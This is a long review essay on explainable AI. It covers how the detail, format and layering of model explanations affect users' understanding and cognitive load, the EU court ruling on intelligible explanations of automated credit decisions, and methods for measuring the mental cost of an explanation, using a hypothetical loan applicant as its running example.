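Differences in the task explain a good part of the conflict. In the music study, people had to say how the recommender worked, and the fullest version included a chart of that, while the apartment buyers had to judge an apartment. The apartment experiments are the strongest evidence here because the same display, with two visible weights, made people better at predicting the model and worse at correcting it. Detail about a model seems to help with questions about the model and distract from questions about the case.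 Herm's easiest explanation fits this pattern, because the marked area kept the student looking at the X-ray. The rise in stress among the clinicians fits less well, since a tumour's location is also a detail about the case, but the rise was small and may have come from the fixed order.

The effect of expertise is less clear. Cognitive load theory predicts that experts can cope with more detail than beginners. The clinicians' steady ratings are consistent with that, as are the older clinicians' reports of less mental demand and stress. But the people who did best with the fullest music explanation had no background in computing, and the financial staff, who know their own cases well, asked for less detail. Their knowledge of loans doesn't make a list of model weights easier to read, which takes knowledge of models. Herm expects that students might come to prefer fuller explanations as they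 get used to such systems. None of these experiments gave the same explanations to beginners and experts and compared the results, so it remains a reasonable guess that experts can use more detail.

None of these studies varied the time available either, though it could matter a great deal. The music listeners spent up to two hours with a researcher and could reread their sheets between songs, while the Mechanical Turk workers received a flat payment of between $1 and $2.50 and so gained by finishing quickly. Herm cites Liao and Varshney's view that complex explanations are preferable when there is no time pressure, because people can go back and discover more in them. In Herm's own data, the global explanation took 17 seconds longer per image than the easiest type, a trivial delay for one patient that would add up over a hospital's morning list. An experiment that gave people the same explanation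 with and without a deadline would be more informative than another comparison of formats.

### What EU law counts as intelligible

Lenders in the European Union cannot set the level of detail by experiment alone, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The EU's highest court interpreted this requirement in February 2025, in a case much like Ms A's.

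The case, C-203/22, concerned a customer in Austria who wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency's explanation was short and useless to her. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

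An expert for the Viennese court handling the dispute went to the other extreme. The expert said the agency should at least give the woman it had scored her data, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check all this, the agency should also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after her own.

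The Court of Justice of the EU held that she has a genuine right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. The court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding what led to it. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

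The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment, adds that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person assessed how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the press release doesn't use the term. It is only a suggestion, so a company may make its decision understandable in another way.

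In Kulesza's terms, "actually applied" means the explanation must be sound, and "concise" means it can be somewhat incomplete. The 2013 study gives little support for this combination, since its sound but incomplete explanations did badly. But those explanations were also complicated, with samples from 100 decision trees, and the judges presumably have something much plainer in mind. None of the study's four versions was sound, short and simple at once.

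The bank could probably comply by telling Ms A which six facts it used, whether each raised or lowered her score, and that a debt ratio of 25% would have got her the loan. Giving her only the counterfactual looks risky, because she must be able to understand which of her data the bank used and how. It is less clear whether the bank could comply by printing only its six weights. The judges objected to complex formulas, and the bank's is about as simple as a scoring formula gets, but a reader still has to do arithmetic to learn anything from it.

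Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold further details. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. It also ruled out national laws, like Austria's, that as a rule deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The full formula may therefore reach an official with the time and training to check it, even when the customer receives only the short version.

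## Can the mental cost of an explanation be measured and kept within a budget?

The EU's highest court wants lenders to give concise explanations, but it did not define "concise" with a number. If the designers at Ms A's bank knew roughly how much mental effort each part of an explanation takes, they could set a budget and look for the most informative explanation that fits. Researchers have tried to measure this effort by timing people as they use explanations, counting the visual pieces in a chart, and calculating how many bits of information an explanation carries. More recent work tries to estimate it from readers' eyes or brain activity while they read.

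### Seconds per rule

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured the mental effort of using an explanation by how many seconds people took. The explanations were decision sets, lists of independent if-then rules. The rules described the needs of aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule, paraphrased from the technical report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), is that if the alien is calm, or is nodding on a sunny day, it should be served either spices or vegetables with grains. Half of the experiments were about meals and half about medicines, where a mistake would seem more serious.

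The researchers made the rules harder in three ways and tested each separately. They varied the length of the rules, from 2 to 10 lines and from 2 to 5 items in each rule's outcome. They varied the number of new concepts, or "cognitive chunks", from one to five. A chunk is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "calm, or nodding on a sunny day". They also varied how often the facts about the alien in question appeared in the rules, from two to five times.

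Of the 900 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 367 remained in the analysis. Most of the others were excluded for failing the practice questions. Participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked someone else's recommendation, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. The table gives the extra time that people who answered correctly needed for each addition.

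| Addition to the rules | Medicines (seconds) | Meals (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more item in each outcome | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 | 0.9 |

New concepts raised response time the most. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence on length is less clear, because the paper's text reports a statistically significant effect only for meals, while the printed results point to medicines. Accuracy hardly changed with any of the additions, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

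Some of the gap between concepts and lines comes from the study's design, because people needed every concept to reach the answer but could scan a ten-line list for the lines that applied. Six seconds is therefore the time added by a concept that the reader has to use, and a definition that most readers can skip might add much less.

The researchers also compared defining a concept once under a name with writing its conditions out in full wherever they applied. They expected names to help, but people were 13 seconds faster with the written-out version for medicines and 8 seconds faster for meals. A name probably saves working memory only when the reader already knows what it stands for. If the bank defined "stretched" as a debt ratio above 40% with a below-average income, a loan officer who used the word every day would save effort, but Ms A would have to learn the word, find it in the rules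 and go back to the definition. Each named concept in the experiment appeared only twice in the rules, so people had little chance to make up for the effort of learning it. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the result holds for familiar concepts and for ones that recur more often.

The question people had to answer mattered as much as the rules. Judging the effect of a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than predicting the recommendation, which is as much time as one to three new concepts added, and people got it wrong more often. Ms A's question, whether less debt would have got her the loan, is also about a changed fact. A budget in seconds would therefore have to specify the question as well as the explanation.

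### Counting the pieces of a chart

People read most explanations of numerical models as charts, and Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, set out to budget those. They work with generalized additive models, in which each input has its own curve and the prediction is the sum of the curves:

y = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

Here y is the prediction, b0 is a constant, and f1(x1) is the height of the first input's curve at that input's value. The bank's linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. With curves, the debt ratio could matter little up to 20% and a great deal above 40%. A model with curves is usually more accurate than the linear one, but the reader has to study one chart for every input.

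The method counts the visual chunks in each chart. Research on graph reading has found that people see a line as a trend and that a reversal breaks the trend in two. A curve therefore has one more chunk than it has peaks and troughs, so one that rises, falls and rises again has three. Inputs with a straight-line effect can share a "lollipop" chart, in which each input gets a thin bar ending in a dot that marks its multiplier. Inputs that the model leaves out add nothing to the count.

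To compare the pieces, the researchers showed each of 305 people one of 27 versions of an explanation of house prices, asked them to memorise it and timed how long they studied it. The logarithm of reading time rose by 0.039 for each chunk of a curve, 0.071 for each straight line with its own graph and 0.048 for each lollipop. If a chunk of a curve has a weight of 1, a straight-line graph has a weight of 1.83 and a lollipop 1.23. The paper's figure of 0.686 for the lollipop is relative to a straight-line graph.

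The calibration supports the method less firmly than its precise figures would imply. The number of pieces, together with people's age and how well they recalled the explanation, accounted for only about a third of the variation in reading time. When the number of curves stayed the same, additional chunks went with slightly shorter reading times. This is probably an accident of the design, since nearly all the curves had a similar number of chunks (about 3.4 each), so the data could not separate the effect of more curves from that of more chunks. The results are good evidence that each additional curve adds reading time, but weak evidence for counting chunks as well.

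To generate simpler explanations, the method fits the curves by minimising this objective:

Σⱼ (yⱼ − Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ ∫ fᵢ″(t)² dt

The first part adds up the squared prediction errors over all the past cases j. The second adds up how sharply each curve bends, and λ sets the price of bending, so a higher λ gives smoother curves and a less accurate model. Neither part contains the chunk count. The budget comes in through a search around this formula, which works as follows:

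1. Rank the inputs by how much they reveal about the outcome, and drop the least informative ones first.
2. Of the remaining inputs, straighten those whose relation to the outcome is already closest to a straight line.
3. Fit the model for each combination of dropped, straightened and curved inputs, raising λ along the way so that the last few curves do not start bending to make up for what is missing.
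4. Work out each model's accuracy and chunk count, and let the designer pick one that meets the budget.

The search doesn't try every combination, so it can miss the best one. The table shows the search applied to an invented version of the bank's model with six curves and a budget of 7.

| Input | Curve in the full model | Chunks | Simplified version | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | Rises slightly, then falls | 2 | Unchanged | 2 |
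| Missed payments | Falls throughout | 1 | Unchanged | 1 |
| Income | Rises, dips, rises | 3 | Smooth rise that levels off | 1 |
| Years in job | Rises, falls, rises, falls | 4 | Lollipop | 1.23 |
| Loan size | Rises, then falls | 2 | Lollipop | 1.23 |
| Account age | Rises, falls, rises | 3 | Dropped | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | | 6.46 |

If the bank drew the two straight effects as separate graphs, the total would be 7.66, which is over the budget. The weights also give a smooth curve with no reversals a count of 1, so replacing the missed-payments curve with a lollipop would raise the total, although most people would call the straight version simpler.

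Abdul and colleagues ran the search on four public datasets: two on house prices, one on the strength of concrete and one on the quality of wine. On two of them, some of the simplified models were as accurate as the full set of curves and took about as little mental effort to read as a short list of linear weights. On a third, the simpler models were less accurate. On the fourth, house prices in Ames, Iowa, the short linear model was already slightly more accurate than the curves, so there was little trade-off to make. How much accuracy a model loses under a budget therefore depends on the data, and a designer can find this out before showing anything to users.

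In the final experiment, 398 people each studied a linear model, a full set of curves or a simplified model that predicted Boston house prices. The researchers had chosen a simplified model that looked particularly promising beforehand. People read it as fast as the linear model and remembered it as well, and they were faster and remembered more than people given the full curves. But when they could see the chart again and had to say how changing one input would change the price, people with the full curves made the smallest errors and people with the linear model the largest, with the simplified model in between. One participant complained that the multipliers left too much arithmetic to the reader. Ratings of mental effort did not differ between the groups.

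An explanation that is easier to memorise can therefore be harder to use, and the budget covers only ease of memorising. The participants were also unusually good at reading charts. Of the 1,858 people who tried the survey, about one in five passed the screening test. The researchers conclude that most lay users could not interpret such explanations well.

### Counting bits

Seconds and chunks depend on the format, so a designer who switched from charts to text would have to calibrate again. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use a more general unit, the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. They explain a system by sorting its inputs into groups and telling people about the groups, and they choose the groups to

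maximise I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

X is the detailed input, Z is the group it belongs to, and Y is what the explanation is about, such as the decision. The informativeness, I(Y;Z), is the number of bits the group gives about the decision. The complexity, I(X;Z), is the number of bits the group keeps about the original input. β is the penalty for each bit of complexity, and raising it produces fewer, coarser groups.

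Suppose the bank looks only at whether an applicant has high debt, missed payments and a low income. This gives eight types of applicant, which we assume are equally common. Naming an applicant's type takes 3 bits, while saying only whether the applicant has high or low debt takes 1 bit. Suppose the bank refuses all four types with high debt but only one of the four with low debt, the type with both missed payments and a low income. Knowing the type settles the decision, so it gives 0.95 bits of information about it. Knowing only the debt group gives 0.55 bits, because an applicant with low debt still has a one-in-four chance of refusal. At a β of 0.1, the eight types score higher (0.95 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.65, against 0.55 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.45). At 0.3, the two groups score higher (0.25 against 0.05).

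A better pair of groups, by this formula, is the five types that the bank refuses and the three that it accepts. This pair takes only 0.95 bits and loses no information about the decision, so it beats both of the other options however heavily the formula weights bits. But Ms A could use it only if she knew which five types were in the first group, and the formula doesn't count the effort of learning that. A group that people can describe in two words takes as many bits as a scattered group of the same size.

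The researchers tested whether the two quantities correspond to workload and understanding. They explained reward functions, the scoring rules that define which outcomes an AI agent should pursue, rather than loans. In one experiment, each square of a five-by-five grid had a value between −1 and +1, and participants saw a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. They then ranked features by importance, drew the most rewarding route across the grid and filled in the NASA-TLX. In the other experiment, the values belonged to colours.

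The researchers measured distortion instead of informativeness. Distortion is the average squared error of the best guess at a square's value from its region. To vary distortion separately from complexity, they built some maps to predict something irrelevant, such as a square's column. These maps had as many regions as the useful ones but revealed little about the values. Each experiment had usable data from about 45 participants. The figures below are rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, and an asterisk marks those that could be due to chance.

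| Relationship | Grid, smooth values | Grid, random values | Colours, smooth values | Colours, irregular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking score | −0.97 | −0.83 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.23* | 0.53 | 0.24* | 0.18* |

Low distortion clearly went with better understanding. Part of this link follows from the design, since nobody can rank two squares correctly if the map gives them the same colour. On the route task, distortion made a clear difference on the grid but not for colours. The link between complexity and workload was much weaker. It was significant in only one of the four cases taken separately, but it was significant in both experiments once the researchers pooled the cases and allowed for differences between people.

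Sanneman and colleagues propose that designers set the highest acceptable workload, look up the complexity it allows, and choose the least distorted explanation at that level. The lookup is difficult because the same complexity can produce different workloads in different tasks. In their pooled estimates, each added unit of complexity raised workload by a similar amount in both tasks, 34 points on the grid and 39 with colours. But the predicted workload at zero complexity was 80 points on the grid and 156 with colours, a difference about as large as the effect of adding two units of complexity.

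### What the counts leave out

The jump from 80 to 156 is probably partly due to layout. On the grid, people saw the heat map on the squares they had to cross. With colours, they had to read the map in one place and apply it in another. Moving the map changes neither the number of regions nor the number of bits. Layout also mattered in the pilot studies for the alien experiments, where the position of the text, the colouring and the choice between rules and paragraphs all affected speed and accuracy. The researchers then used the best layout they had found throughout, so their figure of six seconds per concept applies to a fairly well-designed page.

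The format of an explanation can affect how mentally demanding people find it. In a recent experiment reported in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases using a prototype chatbot that presented its reasoning in different formats. They reported the lowest mental load with decision trees and the highest with flowcharts, although the two look much alike. Format also affected how long they took, but had no detectable effect on diagnostic accuracy.

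None of the three counts accounts for what the reader already knows. *Tracing Visual Expertise in ECG Interpretation*, a pilot study of people reading heart tracings, found that experienced cardiologists were faster and more accurate than less experienced readers, and that their pupils widened less, a sign of lower load. Any count of the peaks in a tracing would be the same for both groups. Lage and colleagues deliberately removed prior knowledge by writing about aliens. This makes the experiment cleaner, but a bank would need to estimate mental load separately for loan officers and applicants.

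These studies also don't account for readers' motivation. All the participants were paid to finish, and Sanneman and colleagues added $20 bonuses for the best performers, but Ms A can stop reading whenever she likes. Someone who gives a letter ten seconds will spend that time and learn nothing if the explanation takes forty seconds to read. Mechanical Turk workers, by contrast, gain by hurrying, and Lage and colleagues note that this may be why people's ratings of difficulty followed their response times so closely.

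The counts are still useful for comparing two versions of the same explanation for the same readers. If one chart has 15 chunks and another has 7, the bank can be fairly confident that the second is quicker to read, even if it can't predict how long a particular customer will need.

### Estimating load as people read

Measuring the reader directly would in principle capture the effects of knowledge, motivation and layout together. Eye tracking is the most practical method so far. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), a study of how people read news written with the help of AI, summarises the signals. Pupils widen with mental effort. Longer fixations, the pauses in which the eye rests on one spot, suggest that the material is hard to process. More saccades, the quick jumps between fixations, suggest searching or rereading. Unlike a questionnaire, eye tracking provides these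 signals while the person is still reading.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed skin lesions in 16 images, first seeing only an AI system's prediction and then also seeing its explanation. The explanation named the features typical of melanoma and marked where they were. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, though some of the gain may come from seeing the same images twice. The dermatologists made more fixations when lesions were complex and when they disagreed with the AI, and the researchers interpreted the extra fixations as a sign of higher cognitive load.

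That reading is plausible, but a doctor who looks again at a suspicious mole may be doing the job well. In *Quantification of Cognitive States via Eye Tracking*, a study of learning in virtual reality, fixations and saccades were highest when learners were overloaded and lowest when they were immersed. Distracted learners mostly fell in between, and the measures did not always distinguish them from immersed ones. Several mental processes evidently affect the same eye movements.

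In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) call gaze "fundamentally ambiguous" for this reason, and their assistant treats it only as a clue. Readers wear glasses that record what is in front of them and where they look. Every half second, a language model notes the word or object the reader is looking at, and a second step searches the resulting list for signs of difficulty, such as going back to the same phrase. The assistant then talks to the reader about the text. The researchers instructed it to hedge and to check its guesses before it explains anything.

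In an experiment with 36 people, readers recalled more with this assistant than with one that had only the text, and they needed fewer words to get help. The assistant was less useful when it misread their gaze. It ran its analysis only after someone had finished the passage, a choice the researchers made after pilot tests to avoid interrupting people in the middle of a difficult paragraph.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures workload more directly, by recording the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. High workload typically raises activity in the theta frequency band at the front of the head and lowers it in the alpha band further back. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, recorded 34 people as they identified objects in noisy pictures, first alone and then with advice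 from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. When the EEG indicated low workload, people relied on the advice appropriately, and they and the AI together did better than either alone. When it indicated high workload, people were much more likely to rely on the advice too much, and they lost that advantage. Heat maps explaining the advice made no significant difference in either case.

The EEG in this experiment measured the difficulty of the picture rather than that of the explanation. This is still relevant to a budget, because a person whose attention is taken up by a decision has less left for an explanation of it. But the participants sat still in a laboratory, wore a cap with 32 electrodes and conductive gel, and had six seconds per picture.

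*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) reports an attempt to apply workload detectors developed in controlled tasks to spoken conversations, which are much messier, and to match the detectors' output to individual words. Such detectors are hard to compare because researchers use many different tasks to induce workload and, as *Machine Learning Performance in EEG-based Mental Workload Classification across Task Types* (2025) points out, have no standard one.

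Clicks and mouse movements would be the easiest signal to collect, since any web page can record them. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check a model for unfairness, but how much participants used the tool did not correlate with their objective understanding, self-reported understanding or cognitive load. Some participants hovered over an item because they were curious and others because they were lost, and both looked the same in the logs.

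Few explanation interfaces act on any of these signals yet. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) found that most explainable AI systems do not adjust their explanations to stress or workload, and called the lack of systems that do so in real time a significant research gap.

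## How are layered explanations built, and do they lighten the load?

A layered explanation has a short first level with more detail beneath it, so readers can decide when they have had enough, even if the interface cannot measure how hard they are working. Designers usually build one with progressive disclosure, in which the screen shows the essentials first and the rest on request. Ms A would open the bank's page, read that the bank declined her loan mainly because of her debts, and then either close the page or press a button for the figures.

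Layering is attractive because it seems to remove the need to choose between a short explanation and an accurate one. The few experiments on it, most of them small, support it less than its popularity would suggest.

### From menus to explanations

In 1996, Ben Shneiderman gave designers of data graphics a rule they still quote: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand. Someone studying a map of ten thousand house sales would see the whole city, narrow the view to one district and price range, and click on a single house for its details. Shneiderman also wanted interfaces to keep a history of the user's actions, so people could undo or retrace their steps.

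Progressive disclosure applies a similar order to a program's controls. In *Progressive Disclosure* (July 2026), the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen gives the example of a phone camera that opens with the shutter, zoom and flash and keeps the specialist settings in a "Pro" mode. His main evidence is a 1984 IBM experiment in which John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers blocked a word processor's advanced functions for some beginners. These beginners learned to type a letter faster than those with the full program and did better on a comprehension test. Those with the full program spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the restricted version made impossible.

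This is good evidence for hiding commands from beginners, but explanations are different. Carroll and Carrithers could block functions that nobody needs for typing a letter, whereas the row a bank hides may be the one that matters most to a particular applicant. Nielsen's arithmetic doesn't apply to explanations either. He cites Hick's law, under which the time to choose among n equally likely options grows with log₂(n + 1), so cutting 30 options to 3 reduces the decision from about 5 bits to 2. But Ms A has to relate the bank's six rows to each other rather than choose one, and that depends on working memory.

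A better argument for explaining on request comes from ordinary conversation. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, base it on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had experimenters break such norms. When asked "How are you?", one experimenter asked whether the question was about health, finances or school work. People found this exasperating, and Springer and Whittaker expect a similar reaction to a system that explains more than anyone asked.

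Chromik and Butz use progressive disclosure to meet an old requirement for expert systems, that they answer follow-up questions. They ask for information on demand, a hierarchical order and a memory of the interaction. On the bank's page, Ms A decides whether to see more, general statements come before particular ones, and the page records what it has already shown her. Without that memory, asking "why?" again would only bring back the first answer. MYCIN already had something similar in its WHY command, which users could repeat.

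### Five layers for one loan

The bank could arrange what it knows about Ms A's application in five layers. The last column below gives a mistake she could easily make if she stopped at that layer.

| Layer | What Ms A sees | What she may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Declined, mainly because of debt" | Her missed payments played no part |
| Largest reasons | Average 62, debt ratio −14, missed payments −9, other factors +7, her score 46 | All the other factors helped her |
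| All contributions | The full table of six factors | Her income is worth only 5 points in total |
| Debt curve | Her score at every debt ratio, reaching 60 at 25% | A ratio of 25% will still be enough next year |
| Data and error rates | Which past loans the model learned from and how often it is wrong | The average error rate applies to her |

The second layer needs the entry "other factors +7" because the two largest reasons alone would bring Ms A to 39 instead of 46. She has one more number to read, but if she later opens the full table, she can check that +5, +3, −2 and +1 add up to 7.

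By the same principle, each layer in the stack should agree with the one beneath it. SHAP-style feature attributions make this fairly easy, because their contributions add up to the score. With everything else unchanged, Ms A's score is 77.5 − 0.7 × her debt ratio, so it falls from 60 at a ratio of 25% to 46 at her actual 45%. The debt curve therefore agrees with the table, which also gives a 14-point drop for debt.

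The agreement depends on the model being linear. Suppose the bank deducts another 6 points from anyone who has both a debt ratio above 40% and a worse payment record than average. Ms A's score is now 40. When SHAP compares her with an average applicant, it splits this penalty equally between her debt ratio and her payment record, so the table gives −17 for debt and −12 for missed payments. But the curve shows that cutting her debt ratio to 25% would raise her score by 20 points, since the whole penalty would disappear. Both figures are right, because the table divides the penalty between its causes while the curve predicts the effect of changing one of them. Ms A would reasonably suspect an error when she moved from one layer to the next. The bank would have to explain the difference or leave out one of the layers.

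The bank can measure one error rate by counting the borrowers who failed to repay, but it can only estimate how many people it wrongly refused, because it never lent to them. Ms A would be most interested in that estimate.

Five levels are also too many for Nielsen, who thinks two are enough for almost every design and guesses that each additional level halves the chance that people will find what it contains. The bank could put the verdict and the largest reasons on the first screen, with the other three layers side by side beneath them, each opened with one click on its own button. Nielsen advises against uninformative labels such as "More...", so the buttons might read "All six factors", "What if my debts were lower?" and "How often is the model wrong?".

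Layers save working memory only when a reader can answer a question within one of them. Ms A can see from the debt curve alone whether paying off debt would get her the loan. To find out whether a better payment record and a smaller loan would do instead, she needs two contributions from the table and the threshold from the curve. If opening the curve closes the table, she has to remember the contributions, an extraneous load that a single page would not have caused. The simplest way for an interface to avoid this is to keep opened layers open.

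### Three designs

Martijn Millecamp and colleagues built simple layered explanations into a music recommender. Listeners can press a "Why?" button to ask about a song, and the explanation comes in two steps, so anyone who wants only a quick reason can skip the second.

Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* tests a more ambitious design. Its 16 participants acted as private lenders on a fictional platform where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The interface, SHAPRap, had a grid with one row per loan and one column per fact. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk and green cells those that lowered it. Box plots beside the grid showed how much each fact had contributed across all the loans, and orange circles marked contributions far outside the usual range. Sentences explaining all this appeared only when people hovered over an item.

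The 16 participants, all with at least a graduate degree, explored the interface for 10 to 15 minutes. On average they rated their understanding at 4.07 out of 7, where 4 meant knowing which facts mattered more than others. Then they predicted the model's output for six loans. Of the 11 who thought they knew at least which facts were important, only six did better than random guessing. Of all 16 participants, six did worse than random guessing.

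Several people liked the written explanations, and one found the graph hard to understand without them. But SHAPRap hid the written explanations and opened with the charts, so its first layer was probably the hardest. Participants felt overwhelmed at first, and one suggested an executive summary for each loan request. The study shows that adding layers doesn't by itself make an explanation easy to start reading, but with 16 people and no other interface for comparison, it can't show how much the order mattered.

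In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) layered the content of the explanation itself. When simple weights are used to explain a complicated model, a single list for all cases is easy to remember but inaccurate, while a new list for each case is accurate but impossible to learn. They therefore used a base list for typical cases and a set of corrections for unusual ones. They compare this to physics teaching, where students learn Newton's mechanics first and relativity later as a correction for very high speeds.

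Their main example is a model of house prices in King County, Washington. In houses of less than 2,500 square feet, each additional thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the explained price. For larger houses the explanation adds an increment of $120,000, which makes $215,000. In general, the explained price is

Σᵣ (wᵣ + Δwᵣ) xᵣ

where xᵣ is the house's value on attribute r, wᵣ is the base weight and Δwᵣ is the increment, which is zero for every typical house. The method chooses the weights by minimising

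Σₖ (explained priceₖ − AI's priceₖ)² + λ Σᵣ |Δwᵣ|

over the houses k in the training data. The second part charges for every increment, so the method keeps an increment only if it makes the explanation noticeably more accurate. A higher λ leaves fewer exceptions to learn.

Suppose that at Ms A's bank the deduction for each percentage point of debt ratio is 0.7 points for most applicants but 1.0 for the self-employed, and that everything else is the same for both groups. Separate lists for the two groups would contain 14 numbers, six weights and a constant in each. A base list with one exception, "+0.3 for debt if self-employed", would contain eight.

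The researchers first measured fidelity, as the average gap between the explained price and the AI's price.

| Explanation | What people have to learn | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| One list for all houses | One list | $68,400 |
| Separate lists for smaller and larger houses | Two lists | $48,500 |
| Base list with increments | One list and its exceptions | $53,800 |
| New list for each house | As many lists as houses | $32,400 |

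Using fewer exceptions reduced accuracy somewhat, but most of the gain over the single list remained. Then 160 people recruited online each used one kind of explanation for 30 houses. For each house, they guessed the AI's price without the explanation, guessed again with it, and then saw the answer.

When guessing house prices unaided, people who had learned the single list were off by $270,100 on average, compared with $172,600 for the other three groups. For larger houses, people who had seen increments or separate lists were off by about $105,000 less than people who had seen a new list for each house. People with the base list and increments were as accurate as people with two separate lists, but faster. They took 47 seconds per unaided guess, the same as people with the single list, while the other two groups took 56.

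This is the best experimental support for layering content, but it is weaker than it looks. Even an error of $172,600 is 29% of the average price. The design was meant to make explanations easier to remember, but the groups' recall clearly differed for only one number, the constant, and for that number the increments were not significantly better than separate lists. Another 336 people failed the screening questions, so the participants were probably better with numbers than most house buyers. The study also did not test disclosure on request, because the interface showed the increments automatically whenever a house was large.

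### Wanting detail and using it

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, found that people's answers about how much detail they want change once they have used the system, so asking them beforehand may not show what the first layer should contain. Their E-meter is a web page that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is while the person types. Its linear model learned weights for 600 words from 6,249 short diary entries. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word by its emotional weight, so that people could see where the rating came from.

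Before using either version, people watched animations of both processing Latin filler text. They expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate, by about a third of a point on the rating scale. Then, with each version, they wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience. Asked which one they would use again, 37 chose the coloured words and 37 the plain gauge. Trust in the two versions did not differ either.

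Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, but scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire were practically the same for both versions. One reason may be that the questionnaire covers the whole task, and writing about a painful week is already hard work, so a few coloured words probably add little.

People's reasons for choosing the gauge are more troubling. Almost a quarter of them believed that it took the context of their writing into account, although it used the same word-by-word model as the coloured version. Others came to dislike the coloured version because it exposed mistakes. For example, the word "isolated" expressed one person's most negative thought, but the E-meter had marked it as unimportant. So people preferred less detail partly because it made the system look more capable than it was.

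For a second study, the researchers interviewed 12 students. Six saw the colours while they wrote, and six saw them only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?". Four of the 12 thought the colours contradicted the gauge. One of them saw more green words than red, yet the gauge was slightly negative. This participant had assumed every word counted equally, and realised only after some thought that one strongly negative word, "upset", had outweighed several mildly positive ones. As with Ms A's 39, both layers were correct, but the obvious sum gave a different answer.

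Another student pressed the button, saw the colours and asked whether it could be clicked again, hoping for bullet points on why the system worked as it did. The researcher replied that there was nothing more to see ("Damn it"). Springer and Whittaker built their proposal for progressive disclosure on this exchange:

1. The first screen shows only the overall rating.
2. One press brings up a sentence saying that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
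3. A second press shows the few words that mattered most.
4. A third press shows the remaining words, and further ones could describe the data and the model.

The step with a few words is a response to students who thought the system coloured far too many. The proposal is sensible, but neither study tested it, and a single student's question inspired it.

In their companion paper on the E-meter, Springer and Whittaker found that transparency helped people who had no idea how the system worked and reassured those who found its rating surprising. It undermined the confidence of people who already had a theory that seemed to fit, because they focused on the flaws. Explaining on request suits this pattern, since surprised users will ask for an explanation while satisfied users won't. But it doesn't help people who are satisfied with a wrong theory, such as those who believed the gauge was reading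 context, because they see no reason to ask.

### Does a button lower the load?

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested progressive disclosure separately from the amount of detail. Their explanations covered an AI system's training data, including how it was collected and what it was meant for, which is the bottom layer of the bank's stack. There were four versions: a summary or a detailed account, each with or without progressive disclosure. The 32 participants used them to assess AI systems, wrote down strengths and weaknesses, and rated their own understanding and cognitive load.

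The detailed explanations raised trust, perceived fairness and self-reported understanding. They also raised cognitive load, but participants still preferred them. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce the load. According to a workshop paper on the same study (Anik and Bunt, 2026, in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*), it also made no meaningful difference to trust or perceived understanding, but people felt they had learned more with it. Even the detailed versions produced a moderate load, averaging 3.5 out of 7, so progressive disclosure may have had little overload to relieve.

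A project page by the study's first author, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, gives a much more favorable account. There, detailed explanations with progressive disclosure were no more demanding than summaries, and participants preferred the summaries. The page also says each person saw only one of the four versions, which would mean about eight people per version. The abstract's finding that participants consistently preferred the detailed explanations is easier to understand if they saw both kinds. Where the accounts conflict, the abstract and the workshop paper are better sources, because they agree with each other and both researchers signed them.

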